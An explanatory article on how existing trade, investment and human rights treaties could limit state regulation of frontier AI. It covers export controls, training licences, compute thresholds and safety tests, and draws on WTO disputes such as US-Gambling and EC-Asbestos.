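# How existing international treaties limit the regulation of frontier AI

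## Which AI rules can conflict with a treaty, and how does a treaty bind a state?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. Governments have started to regulate it because they fear cyberattacks, new weapons, and systems that escape their makers' control. But since the Second World War, most states have made treaties that commit them to how they will treat people and foreign goods, services, inventions and investors. The broadest commitments are those of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, according to its *Trading with Intelligence* (2025). States have also signed human rights conventions and more than two thousand investment treaties, most of them between two states.

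The main WTO treaties date from 1994 and do not mention AI, but they can still apply to it. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers any government measure affecting trade in services, whatever technology delivers the service. In 2009, the WTO's appeal court, the Appellate Body, rejected China's argument that its promise to open the distribution of sound recordings covered physical discs but not music sent over the internet. No tribunal seems to have ruled yet on a measure aimed at frontier AI, so much of what lawyers say about such measures is inference from older cases.

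### Four kinds of measure

An export control requires exporters to get a government licence before they send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. The best-known example in AI is the American system of controls on advanced chips. Its latest version took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says this version adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the destinations that need a licence, with an exclusion for buyers headquartered in the United States. It also covers chips for data centres that rent large amounts of compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models, to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the purpose is to protect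 national security by stopping buyers from getting round the chip controls by renting computers in third countries.

A licence to train would require a developer to get permission before a training run above a set amount of compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. No state appears to require one. Some laws do set compute thresholds, and *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares them, treats the EU's AI Act as the most concrete. A developer that crosses such a threshold takes on duties such as reporting and testing but does not need a permit. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models and expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

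Proposals go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules in place, according to its sponsors' summary (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the result as a permit system for work on "advanced" AI. Another pending bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a model is released (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Two of them would license or monitor training runs that use at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and one would start at 10²² FLOP, a thousand times lower.

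Two American states already require AI developers to disclose information about their models. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must post information about each model's intended use and any restrictions on it, and a violation can cost $1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold but applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the National Law Review, it also covers models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one or its output. Both laws require reports of safety incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that both bind only model developers, so a company that only rents out computing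 power has no obligations under either.

The European Commission can act on the model itself. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, has been able to demand information, require measures against a risk and fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though the Commission describes technical dialogue with providers as its first choice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the usual route, in which the office may open a structured dialogue before it requests anything, and if the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

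These categories can overlap. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), this was the first use of such controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic could not limit Fable 5 to American citizens, so it switched both models off for everyone. The export rule therefore had the effect of a worldwide restriction for eighteen days, until the department lifted the controls.

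Two weeks after the controls began, another American developer, OpenAI, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy body critical of the administration, concludes that developers now in effect need a licence to release models. Whether or not that is right, making a request informally does little to protect a government under trade law. In the 1980s Japan pressed its chipmakers, without a binding order, not to export below certain prices. In 1988 a panel, the first tribunal to hear a trade dispute, held that this guidance restricted exports just as a formal rule would have, because the companies had reason to comply and the system depended on government action.

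### What a treaty does to a state, and to its laws

A treaty binds only the states that consented to it, and consent can be partial. Under GATS, each member lists the service sectors it agrees to open, and some of the heaviest duties apply only to those sectors. The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other, so a Chinese AI company that loses money because of an American rule can invoke such a treaty only if it invested through a company in a third country that has one with the United States. The European Union is a WTO member in its own right, so a trade complaint about the AI Act would name the EU as defendant.

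In discussing what a future AI treaty might look like, Baker (2024) notes in *International law and advanced AI* that international law rarely places obligations directly on corporations. States normally accept the duty and impose it on companies through domestic legislation. For example, the government that regulates Anthropic can breach a WTO agreement, but Anthropic itself cannot.

A domestic law can remain in force even if it breaches a treaty. International law determines whether the state has violated its obligations, but the state's courts look to domestic law to decide whether to keep applying the statute. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules, bars a state from using its own law to excuse a breach. (The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts most of its rules as customary law.) When Congress approved the WTO treaties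 in 1994, it provided that federal statutes prevail over them and that only the federal government may ask a court to strike down a state law for conflicting with them. The EU's Court of Justice normally refuses to review whether EU legislation complies with WTO rules. A developer that believes the RAISE Act or the AI Act violates trade law therefore has little hope of winning on that ground in an American court or the EU court, and has to persuade a government to take up the complaint.

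An act can be lawful under a state's domestic law and still breach its international obligations. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexicans sentenced to death by American states of their right to consular help, and that it had to review their cases. Texas declined to do so. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the judgment was not enforceable in Texas courts and that the president could not make it so, and Texas executed one of the 51, José Medellín, that August. The execution was lawful in Texas, but the International Court found in 2009 that it had put the United States in breach of an order the court had issued weeks before the execution.

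The case also shows that a national government is responsible for the actions of its states and provinces. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's own, whether the organ belongs to the central government or to a territorial unit. The articles are not a treaty, but tribunals treat them as largely a statement of existing law. Among the trade treaties, GATS defines a member's measures to include those of regional and local governments. Its counterpart for goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), obliges members to take the reasonable measures available to them to make those governments comply. If those governments still do not comply, the rules on compensation and retaliation apply.

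India brought a WTO complaint against the United States over renewable energy incentives in several states, including California, that paid more for locally made equipment. In 2019 a panel found that the incentives breached the duty not to favour domestic goods. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December of that year, and the two governments settled in 2023. A complaint about California's SB 53 would also be brought against the United States. The federal government would have to defend a law that Congress did not write, and if it lost and California refused to change the law, the retaliation could fall on exporters in other states. Such a complaint looks unlikely because nothing in SB 53's compute threshold singles out foreign developers. A state law that required testing by a local laboratory, for example, would be far more open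 to challenge.

### Breach first, then exception

Under most of these treaties, a tribunal first decides whether the measure breaches a duty. If it does, the tribunal then decides whether an exception excuses the breach.

Two duties recur across trade and investment treaties. Most-favoured-nation treatment is the duty to treat one foreign country's goods, services or investors no worse than another's. A rule that requires a licence to export chips to Malaysia, but not to export the same chips elsewhere, could breach this duty. National treatment is the duty to treat foreign goods, services or investors no worse than domestic ones. A safety law could breach it by letting local developers file a report while requiring foreign developers to admit inspectors.

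Discrimination need not be deliberate. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) argues that AI policies may discriminate among foreign companies "with or without direct intent", and counts export controls on chips among the policies that could violate trade norms. The frontier developers named by the Center for American Progress are all American or Chinese, so a European rule for frontier models falls mostly on foreign companies even if it mentions no country. A complainant could point to that effect, but it would not prove a breach by itself, because a tribunal would still have to ask whether the foreign and domestic products or services are comparable and whether the rule puts the foreign ones at a competitive disadvantage.

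The complaining state must prove the breach, and the defending state must then prove that it qualifies for an exception. The general exceptions in GATT and GATS excuse measures taken for listed aims, such as protecting human life, provided the measure does not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protectionism. For some of these aims, including protecting life, the state must also show that the measure is necessary. For several others in GATT, a looser link between the measure and the aim is enough. The security exception excuses measures that a state considers necessary for its essential security interests, in circumstances the treaty lists.

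A compute threshold shows how much this step can matter. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capability while staying under a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and using more compute when the model runs. It estimates that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design might need only 10²⁴ in another. Suppose a state licensed training above 10²⁵ FLOP and a foreign developer's government complained. That government could argue that the rule burdens one company's model while an equally dangerous one needs no licence, and question whether such a rule is necessary to protect life. The state might answer that an imperfect threshold still lowers the risk, but no tribunal has heard either argument.

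Some treaties combine the two steps differently. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which governs product rules and testing, has no list of general exceptions, and a panel weighs the state's aim when deciding whether the state breached the agreement. Many older investment treaties also lack general exceptions, so arbitrators consider a measure's public purpose when they judge whether the state treated the investor fairly. In human rights law, a few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, have no exceptions. States may restrict others, including free expression, if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary for a legitimate aim.

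### Who can complain, and for what

A state's exposure depends as much on who may sue as on what the treaty forbids.

| Body of law | Who can complain | Who decides | What a successful complainant can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO treaties, including TRIPS, which protects patents, copyright and trade secrets | Another WTO member | A panel, then in principle the Appellate Body | A ruling that the state must bring the measure into line; if it does not, permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs. No damages for past losses |
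| Regional and bilateral trade agreements | Another party to the agreement | Usually a panel formed for the case | Much the same: a change to the measure, agreed compensation, or suspension of trade benefits |
| Investment treaties | A foreign investor; sometimes its home state | Arbitrators | Money, normally without repeal of the measure |
| Human rights treaties | A private person, usually after trying the national courts; in some systems a company or another state | A regional court or a UN committee | A finding of violation. Courts can also award compensation; the committees' views do not bind |

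At the WTO, an AI developer needs a government to bring its case, and that government has other interests to weigh. Even if the government wins, the developer receives no money. Under an investment treaty, the developer can sue on its own and claim damages. Human rights complaints depend heavily on which state adopted the measure. A company can take any of the 46 members of the Council of Europe to the European Court of Human Rights, but no international human rights court has jurisdiction over the United States.

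### One measure, several treaties

Each treaty covers a subject (goods, services, secrets, investments, persons), and one rule can affect several. The American chip rule restricts shipments of hardware, which are trade in goods, to limit what data centres can rent out, which is a service. In the 1990s the Appellate Body accepted that GATT and GATS can both apply to the same measure, so a complainant may plead both. Model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, are harder to classify. They are part of a good when sold inside a robot and look like a service when reached through a website, but their status is unsettled when a customer abroad downloads the file.

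Australia's law on plain tobacco packaging shows that a single law can be challenged in several forums. Tobacco companies challenged it in Australia's High Court, Philip Morris brought an arbitration under an investment treaty between Australia and Hong Kong, and several tobacco-exporting states complained at the WTO under the TBT Agreement and TRIPS. Australia won every case, but the last one ended in 2020, more than eight years after Parliament passed the law.

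A licensing requirement for large training runs could also prompt claims under several treaties. A foreign government could challenge it as a barrier to trade in services, and a foreign developer with a local data centre could claim that it ruined an investment. If applicants had to disclose technical secrets, TRIPS would also apply. Each tribunal would apply only the duties and exceptions of its own treaty, so a security exception that justified the requirement at the WTO would be of little help in an arbitration under an investment treaty without one.

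## Can a state license computing power or AI services without breaking its services commitments?

Chips are goods under GATT, while renting compute or querying a model online is a service under GATS. Downloaded weights are harder to classify, because the buyer keeps a copy and can run it without the seller, as with a good, but customs officers have nothing to inspect. In WTO talks that began in 1998, the EU argued that everything delivered electronically is a service, while the United States wanted to keep the option of treating some digital products as goods. The members never settled the question.

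Whether AI counts as a good or a service matters because GATT's duties cover all goods and include a general ban on import and export quotas, whereas the strictest GATS duties apply only in sectors a member has opened. A country that made no commitments on computer services could block a foreign chatbot without breaching those duties, but it would need an exception to ban the same model's weights if they arrived on a hard drive. The TBT Agreement's rules on product testing also apply only to goods. Most licensing proposals target training runs, cloud providers or online access, so they fall mainly under GATS.

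### How GATS works

GATS divides trade in services into four "modes of supply". In mode 1 the service crosses the border, as when someone in Paris queries a model running in Virginia. In mode 2 the customer goes abroad to use the service. In mode 3 the supplier sets up abroad, as when an American cloud company builds a data centre in Ireland. In mode 4 the supplier sends a person, such as an engineer who flies in to install a system.

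Each member has a schedule, a table that lists, by sector and for each mode of supply, the limits it keeps on foreign suppliers. "None" means the member keeps no limits and so has promised full access, while "Unbound" means it has promised nothing. Most-favoured-nation treatment applies even in sectors a member left out of its schedule, unless it listed an exemption when it joined.

Two heavier duties depend on a country's schedule of commitments. The market access duty, in Article XVI, forbids six kinds of restriction, even when they affect domestic companies equally: caps on the number of suppliers, the value of transactions, the quantity of output or the number of staff, requirements to use a particular legal form, and limits on foreign ownership. Under the national treatment duty, in Article XVII, a rule with identical wording for foreign and domestic suppliers can still be a breach if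 it puts the foreign suppliers at a competitive disadvantage.

Article VI covers domestic regulation, including licensing conditions that do not amount to a cap. In the sectors it has opened, a state must administer its rules reasonably, objectively and impartially, and decide on applications within a reasonable time. The article also required members to negotiate rules to keep licensing requirements from being more burdensome than necessary, but they have never agreed on a general test of that kind. Peng, in *Data-Driven Platform as Service*, considers this part of the article too weak to promote good regulation. In 2021, nearly seventy members, including the United States, the EU, China and the United Kingdom, agreed on further procedural duties, such as publishing licensing criteria.

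### What four governments promised on computer services

Most members based their schedules on a 1991 list of sectors that has no entry for AI. Peng notes that commentators disagree about where search engines belong on it. But the list does include data processing, and the UN product classification it draws on has a category that fits renting compute fairly well, called "time-sharing services", in which a customer buys only computer time.

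The United States and the EU both listed no limits on computer services in their schedules, whether supplied across borders or through a local establishment, though some EU countries keep reservations of their own. The United Kingdom largely kept the EU's entries when it left. China's schedule, from 2001, sets no limits on cross-border data processing or time-sharing, but it requires joint ventures for some software services. China also regulates cloud computing as a telecommunications service, and its schedule caps foreign ownership of joint ventures in that sector at 50%. The American government has objected to this for years.

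China has read services commitments broadly when its own companies were at risk. In 2020, when the Trump administration moved to bar Americans from downloading TikTok and WeChat, China argued, according to Peng, that American commitments on computer services, advertising and several other sectors covered both apps, but no panel ruled on the argument.

### Can an old promise cover a new technology?

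The 2009 ruling on online music, *China – Publications*, suggests that a services commitment can cover new technologies. China's commitment on sound recordings covered joint ventures with foreign companies, but its law kept those ventures from distributing music online. China submitted evidence that online music services had started there only in the early 2000s, around the time it joined the WTO, and argued that other countries should negotiate for access to new markets rather than litigate for it. The United States replied that members would then have to renegotiate their commitments with every new technology. The Appellate Body reasoned that members take on these obligations indefinitely, and that the words in China's schedule were generic enough for their meaning to change over time.

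Peng observes that, on that reasoning, almost every commitment would update automatically as technology advances, and that nobody has explained how to tell a new service from a new way of delivering an old one. Japan guarded against this in the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, by reserving the right to restrict any service that was not technically feasible when the agreement took effect.

A second dispute, *China – Electronic Payment Services*, concerned how to classify a service with many parts. The United States complained about rules that favoured UnionPay, the Chinese card network. China argued that card processing was several separate services, some of which it had never opened. In 2012 the panel held that the parts formed a single service and that China's entry on payment services covered all of it. The United States still lost much of its market access case, because China had promised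 very little on cross-border supply.

By the same logic, an AI tool that reads X-rays is probably a medical service, so a commitment on data processing would not open the market to it. A general-purpose model is harder to classify because it may write code, draft a contract and answer a medical question in one conversation. A foreign government would have its strongest argument against a licence that restricts computing itself, because the four schedules cover computing most clearly.

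### US-Gambling: how a ban became a quota of zero

In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean state with a large online betting industry, complained that American law kept its bookmakers out of the United States. The American schedule does not mention gambling, but it has an entry for "other recreational services (except sporting)", with "None" beside mode 1. The United States argued that "sporting" includes betting, so the exception in brackets excluded gambling from the entry.

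The panel consulted thirteen dictionary definitions and disagreed. On appeal, the WTO's Appellate Body found this use of dictionaries too mechanical but reached the same result for different reasons (*United States*, 2005). The American entry closely followed the 1991 list of sectors. That list refers to the UN classification, which puts gambling under "other recreational services", not "sporting services". Several drafts of the American schedule had also included a note that its coverage matched the list. The United States had therefore committed to opening its gambling market, although it said it had never meant to.

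The next dispute was over what counts as a cap. Three federal laws prohibited remote betting. The United States argued that none of them could be a numerical quota because none set a number. The Appellate Body answered that a total ban does set a number, because it limits the number of suppliers to zero. It agreed with the panel that a member that wants to keep a complete prohibition should leave the sector out of its schedule.

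Many trade lawyers dislike this reasoning. Regan (2007), in *A Gambling Paradox*, argues that a ban that treats domestic and foreign suppliers alike is not a quota. Ortino (2008), in *Comment*, contends that Article XVI prohibits the measures it lists so strictly because they presumably serve no legitimate public purpose, which is a reason to read the list narrowly. Both have a point, since almost any safety rule bans something. But the ruling is still the leading authority, and it would cover a state that opened its data processing market and then banned a kind of AI service.

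Scholars have applied GATS to such bans. According to *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* (2021), banning commercial facial recognition software could conflict with market access duties. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, finds that the EU AI Act's prohibitions on certain AI systems could conflict with WTO rules.

Licensing is less open to challenge than a ban. In the same WTO report, the Appellate Body declined to draw a general line between quantitative measures, which Article XVI covers, and qualitative ones, which other articles cover. A licence that any supplier can get by meeting a safety standard looks qualitative. However, the panel had found that a member with a full commitment may not ban part of a sector or one means of delivery, and the United States did not properly appeal that finding. A complainant could use the finding to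 argue that refusing licences for the largest models is a zero quota on that part of the market.

### The general exceptions test

The United States then invoked the general exceptions in Article XIV of GATS. To apply them, a tribunal first asks whether the measure serves a listed aim and has the required link to it. It then asks whether the measure complies with the article's opening clause, which bans arbitrary discrimination and disguised protectionism.

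The United States relied on the exception for public morals and public order. A footnote limits the public order part to a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. The Appellate Body accepted that money laundering, fraud, underage gambling and compulsive gambling were concerns of this kind.

It then had to decide whether the laws were necessary. This involves weighing the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to that aim and how much the measure restricts trade, then comparing the measure with possible alternatives. "Necessary" here means something much closer to "indispensable" than to "helpful".

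Once the state has made an initial case that its measure is necessary, it has to rebut only the less restrictive alternatives that the complainant names. It can show that an alternative is not reasonably available because it lacks the capacity to carry it out, the cost would be prohibitive, or the alternative would not achieve its chosen level of protection. The panel had faulted the United States for refusing to negotiate with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed this because the outcome of talks is uncertain and a tribunal cannot compare it with an existing law. Antigua had offered no other workable alternative, so the Appellate Body found the American laws necessary. A state that licenses AI training could cite this finding if a complainant argued that it should have sought an international agreement first.

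The defence failed at the second stage on the narrow ground that another American statute, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let domestic companies take bets on horse races by telephone or online. The United States replied that this civil statute could not override its criminal laws, but it did not persuade the panel, and the Appellate Body left that finding in place. The panel had also objected that prosecutors seemed not to have acted against three American betting companies. The Appellate Body rejected this objection because five examples of enforcement or non-enforcement were too few to show discrimination.

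### What Antigua won

The United States had until April 2006 to comply, and in March 2007 a panel found that it had not, according to the US Trade Representative's history of the case, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*. Antigua asked for permission to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and the United States proposed $500,000. In December 2007, the arbitrators set the figure at $21 million in the WTO's *United States* (2007). The award was far below Antigua's request mostly because the American defence had partly succeeded. The majority, with one arbitrator disagreeing, assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races, so they counted only Antigua's lost horse-racing business.

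The award let Antigua suspend its duties to protect American intellectual property, up to that value. Retaliation normally targets the kind of trade in dispute, but the arbitrators accepted that this would not be "practicable or effective" for Antigua, according to the award text reproduced in *The Gambling Arbitration* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2007). A country that small would mostly hurt itself by shutting out American services.

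Antigua had still not used the remedy as of June 2014, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014), and USTR still lists the dispute as pending. The United States kept its ban and began withdrawing its gambling commitment, which GATS allows in return for compensation to affected members. A small complainant can therefore win almost every legal point and change very little. The EU or China would have far more leverage with the same ruling, because each buys enough from the United States for retaliation to hurt.

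### A worked example: a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose the United Kingdom, which has full commitments on computer services, passed a law requiring a licence for any training run in the country above 10²⁵ FLOP. The law would also require cloud providers serving British customers to verify who those customers are and report anyone who rents enough compute to reach the threshold.

GATS would almost certainly apply, because it covers measures "affecting" trade in services and tribunals have read that word broadly. The customer checks regulate a cloud service directly. The training licence affects services less directly, because a developer that trains a model on its own chips is not yet selling anything. But the licence affects what the developer can sell later. Whether the law breaches a GATS duty would depend on how Parliament wrote it.

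| Feature of the law | Duty at stake | Likely result before any exception |
|---|---|---|
| Every applicant that meets published safety conditions gets a licence | Domestic regulation | Probably no breach, if officials decide fairly and on time |
| The regulator grants at most five licences a year | Market access | Probably a breach, as a cap on suppliers |
| The regulator grants no licences for now | Market access | Probably a breach, as a zero quota |
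| Applicants must show that the market needs another model | Market access | Probably a breach, since Article XVI names such "economic needs tests" |
| British laboratories need no licence | National treatment | Breach |
| Developers from allied countries need no licence | Most-favoured-nation treatment | Breach |

The United Kingdom would have an extra argument on the second and third rows. Under a footnote to Article XVI, the ban on output caps does not cover limits on "inputs for the supply of services". Compute is an input to a model, so a cap on training might fall outside that ban. The footnote does not apply to the separate ban on caps on the number of suppliers, and it would help less with a limit on how much compute a cloud company may sell, because compute is that company's output. No tribunal seems to have considered the point.

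Even the licence in the first row carries some risk. Until members agree on a general necessity test, Article VI prohibits licensing requirements that undermine a commitment if they are more burdensome than necessary (or fail related criteria) and if nobody could reasonably have expected them when the member made the commitment. Nobody in 1994 expected a licence to train a neural network, so the dispute would be about whether the licence is too burdensome. This provision seems never to have decided a case, so it is hard to say how much it would limit such a licence.

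If a tribunal did find a breach, the United Kingdom would probably rely on the exceptions for protecting life and maintaining public order. *US-Gambling* suggests that it could easily show that its aim is important. It would be harder to show that the measure works, because there are ways around a compute threshold, though the American ban in that case did not have to stop all illegal betting to count as contributing to its aim. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* predicts that tribunals will struggle with such technical evidence.

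A complainant could also argue that the second half of the law makes a licence unnecessary, because if cloud providers already report large training runs, the regulator knows about them in time to inspect any that worry it. The United Kingdom could answer that a company with its own data centre has no cloud provider to report it, and that a report does not stop a dangerous run. For the second answer to succeed, it would have to persuade a tribunal that training itself is dangerous, even before anyone releases the model. If the danger comes mainly from release, a licence at release would restrict less trade.

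Finally, the law would have to satisfy the opening clause. An exemption for a national laboratory could make it fail, as the horse-racing statute did with the American law. The customer checks raise a similar problem if foreign cloud companies have to open a British office to carry them out while domestic ones only have to add a form to their website.

### When a threshold catches mostly American companies

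WTO tribunals have ruled on measures that apply to products from every country but fall mostly on foreign ones. Chile taxed spirits by strength, at 27% up to 35 degrees of alcohol and 47% above 39 degrees. The 27% rate applied to about three-quarters of domestic production, and the 47% rate applied to about 95% of competing imports. In 1999 the Appellate Body found that this breached GATT's rule on taxing domestic and imported products, even though Chilean spirits above 39 degrees were also taxed at 47%.

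In a services dispute, a complainant would first have to show that the foreign and domestic services are "like", which depends mainly on whether they compete. If customers switch between a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and one trained with 10²⁴, a tribunal would probably find them alike, though a developer might call them different products. The complainant would then have to show that the threshold itself worsens the competitive position of foreign suppliers as a group. In a 2016 case about Argentina's financial rules, the Appellate Body held that the state's reasons for a measure are relevant under the exceptions, not at this step.

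A European state with a licensing threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could lose a national-treatment claim if its own developers all train below the threshold and compete with the American models above it. Its position would be much stronger if a domestic company such as France's Mistral also crossed the threshold and carried the same burden. The complainant could also argue that the threshold violates most-favoured-nation treatment because it burdens American developers and spares those from other countries, such as Canada or Japan. This claim would not depend on the state's schedule of commitments.

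A revenue threshold is harder to defend than a compute threshold because training compute is a rough measure of what a model can do, while a company's sales are a poor guide to whether its model is dangerous. If a European government copied the $500 million threshold in New York's RAISE Act, it would probably argue that small companies cannot afford the paperwork. That reason is sensible but may not satisfy the opening clause. In a 2007 dispute over Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, the Appellate Body held that discrimination is arbitrary when the reason for it is unconnected to the measure's aim, and sparing small companies expense does nothing to protect life.

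The United States has already objected to revenue thresholds. In 2019 its trade office concluded that France's digital services tax, which applied only to companies with large worldwide revenues, discriminated against American firms, and the United States threatened tariffs on French goods. It acted outside the WTO, and no WTO panel ruled on the tax. A government that wants to ease the burden on small developers would be safer giving them simpler forms or more time than exempting them, because every company with a dangerous model would still need a licence.

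## Can a state require safety tests or ban a model under trade law?

A government that wants to keep dangerous models off its market could require a safety test before sale or ban a model outright. If customers use the model online, GATS applies, as it does to licensing. If the model is built into a product the customer buys, such as a robot, car or server, the state probably also has to comply with the TBT Agreement.

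The TBT Agreement deals with three types of product rule. A technical regulation is a mandatory rule about a product's characteristics, such as a limit on lead in toys. A standard is similar but voluntary. A conformity assessment procedure is a way of checking that a product complies, such as a laboratory test. A law on dangerous capabilities would probably contain a technical regulation (what a model must not be able to do) and a conformity assessment procedure (how the regulator checks).

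### Is a rule about a model a technical regulation?

The leading case on what counts as a technical regulation is *EC – Asbestos*. In 1996 France banned asbestos fibres and products containing them, and Canada, which exported asbestos, complained. In 2001 the WTO Appellate Body held that a technical regulation must apply to an identifiable group of products, lay down one or more of their characteristics, and be mandatory. A characteristic can be any objectively definable feature or quality, including the absence of something. The French decree qualified because it required products to be free of asbestos. A ban on the raw fibres alone might not have qualified, because it would not have prescribed any characteristic.

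On this reasoning, a law barring the sale of any server whose model can help a novice make a nerve agent would prescribe a characteristic. An order banning one named model, with no general rule behind it, might not prescribe one. A complainant would then have to rely on GATT, which might suit the state because it could use GATT's general exceptions.

It is less clear whether the definition covers rules on how developers train their models. It includes production methods only if they are "related" to a product's characteristics. In 2014, in a dispute over the EU's ban on seal products, the Appellate Body held that rules about who had hunted the seal, and why, did not describe the product's characteristics. It declined to say exactly which production methods count. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, points to a later dispute over palm oil, in which a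 panel treated a biofuel's "renewable" status as a characteristic. Azevedo asks whether being a "safe" AI system could also be a characteristic, but does not answer.

It is also unclear whether the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* covers software with no physical product. The agreement applies to "all products, including industrial and agricultural products", which lawyers take to mean goods, and it is unsettled whether downloaded model weights are goods. Governments have still notified the WTO of their AI rules. The EU listed its AI Act, which covers software sold on its own, under a code for information technology, and Kenya listed its code of practice for AI under the customs heading for electrical machinery. Azevedo concludes that members do not seem to ask whether AI is a good or a service when they fill in the notification form, so a WTO panel would have to decide that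 itself.

### The main duties

| Article | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | Treat imported products no worse than like products made at home or in any other country |
| 2.2 | Restrict trade no more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, taking account of the risks if the aim is not met |
| 2.4 | Base its rule on relevant international standards, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for the aim |
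| 2.9 | Notify other members of a draft that may significantly affect trade, and consider their comments, if there is no relevant international standard or the draft departs from one |
| 5 | Run its tests on equal terms for foreign and domestic suppliers, no more strictly than necessary, and as fast as possible |

Article 2.2 lists human safety and national security among its legitimate aims, and the list is not exhaustive. The complainant has to prove that the rule is too restrictive, usually by showing that a milder one would work as well. This makes the article easier for a state to satisfy than the general exceptions, where the state has the initial burden of proof. The Appellate Body seems never to have found a breach of Article 2.2. States that lost cases under this agreement mostly lost because of discrimination.

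### The AI Act at the TBT Committee

The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, about seven months after the Commission proposed it. After a member notifies a draft, others can send comments or raise a "specific trade concern" in the TBT Committee, where officials question each other's rules. China raised one in March 2022. It considered the draft's definition of AI systems too broad and asked the EU to drop a provision that gave the authorities access to source code.

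The EU replied that the definition had to be neutral between technologies to last, and that it drew on the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It said that officials would have to make a reasoned request for source code, and would need the code to check whether a high-risk system complied. At later meetings China asked about the testing procedures and whether the fines were proportionate. The EU answered that it had modelled the fines on its data protection law.

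The final Act has a narrower definition, and it gives officials the source code of a high-risk system only if tests and documents have proved insufficient. Both changes went in the direction China wanted, but there is no public evidence that its questions caused them. Those questions did not concern frontier AI. The 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, and European legislators added one later.

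Azevedo finds these discussions superficial, saying they rarely examine technical merits, and notes that governments settle many concerns bilaterally without publishing the outcome. Still, the Committee deals with far more rules than any tribunal. By July 2024, members had sent it more than 54,000 notifications and raised 835 concerns, while only 11 disputes had ended in rulings under the agreement. Members sent a record 5,206 notifications in 2025, according to Business and Maritime West Africa. A government that objects to a foreign AI test will probably raise it in the Committee long before it considers litigation.

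### Soprana's study of the prohibited systems

Marta Soprana's *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* uses the AI Act's prohibitions as a case study. These include bans on systems that manipulate people in harmful ways and on "social scoring", which means rating people by their behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated settings. Soprana argues that the Act meets all three parts of the asbestos test because it applies to products that use AI, lays down characteristics according to risk, and makes compliance mandatory. The study finds a possible conflict with WTO rules under both the TBT Agreement and GATS. Soprana also suggests that trade law could help governments design AI rules.

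The same prohibition could therefore face two different claims. A talking doll that manipulates children is a good, so a complainant would use the TBT Agreement. Because the ban applies equally to European dolls, the complainant would probably have to show that a milder rule would protect children just as well. A manipulative chatbot is a service, and under GATS an equal ban can still breach a market access commitment, as US restrictions on online gambling did. The EU would then have to rely on the general exceptions. It therefore seems more exposed under GATS, although most panels would take its aims seriously.

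The TBT Agreement also may not cover all of the Act's prohibited list. The Act bans emotion-inference software when employers or schools use it, but allows the same software for medical or safety reasons. That looks more like a rule about the buyer's conduct than about the product. Azevedo has a similar worry about AI regulation in general, since much of it aims to protect privacy and human rights, which may have little to do with a system's technical characteristics.

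### How much evidence does a state need?

Article 2.2 lists "available scientific and technical information" as one factor in assessing risks. It does not require a formal risk assessment and sets no standard of proof. Tribunals have discussed evidence mostly in disputes under other treaties, so some of what they said does not apply to AI.

In the asbestos case, the Appellate Body found that the TBT Agreement applied to the French ban but decided the case under GATT. It accepted that each WTO member may choose its own level of health protection. Canada had proposed "controlled use", in which trained workers handle asbestos safely. The Appellate Body held that this was not a real alternative to the ban, because France had decided to stop the spread of asbestos-related disease and controlled use would leave some people exposed. It also held that a state need not quantify the risk, and that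 it may in good faith follow a minority of scientists if they are qualified and respected.

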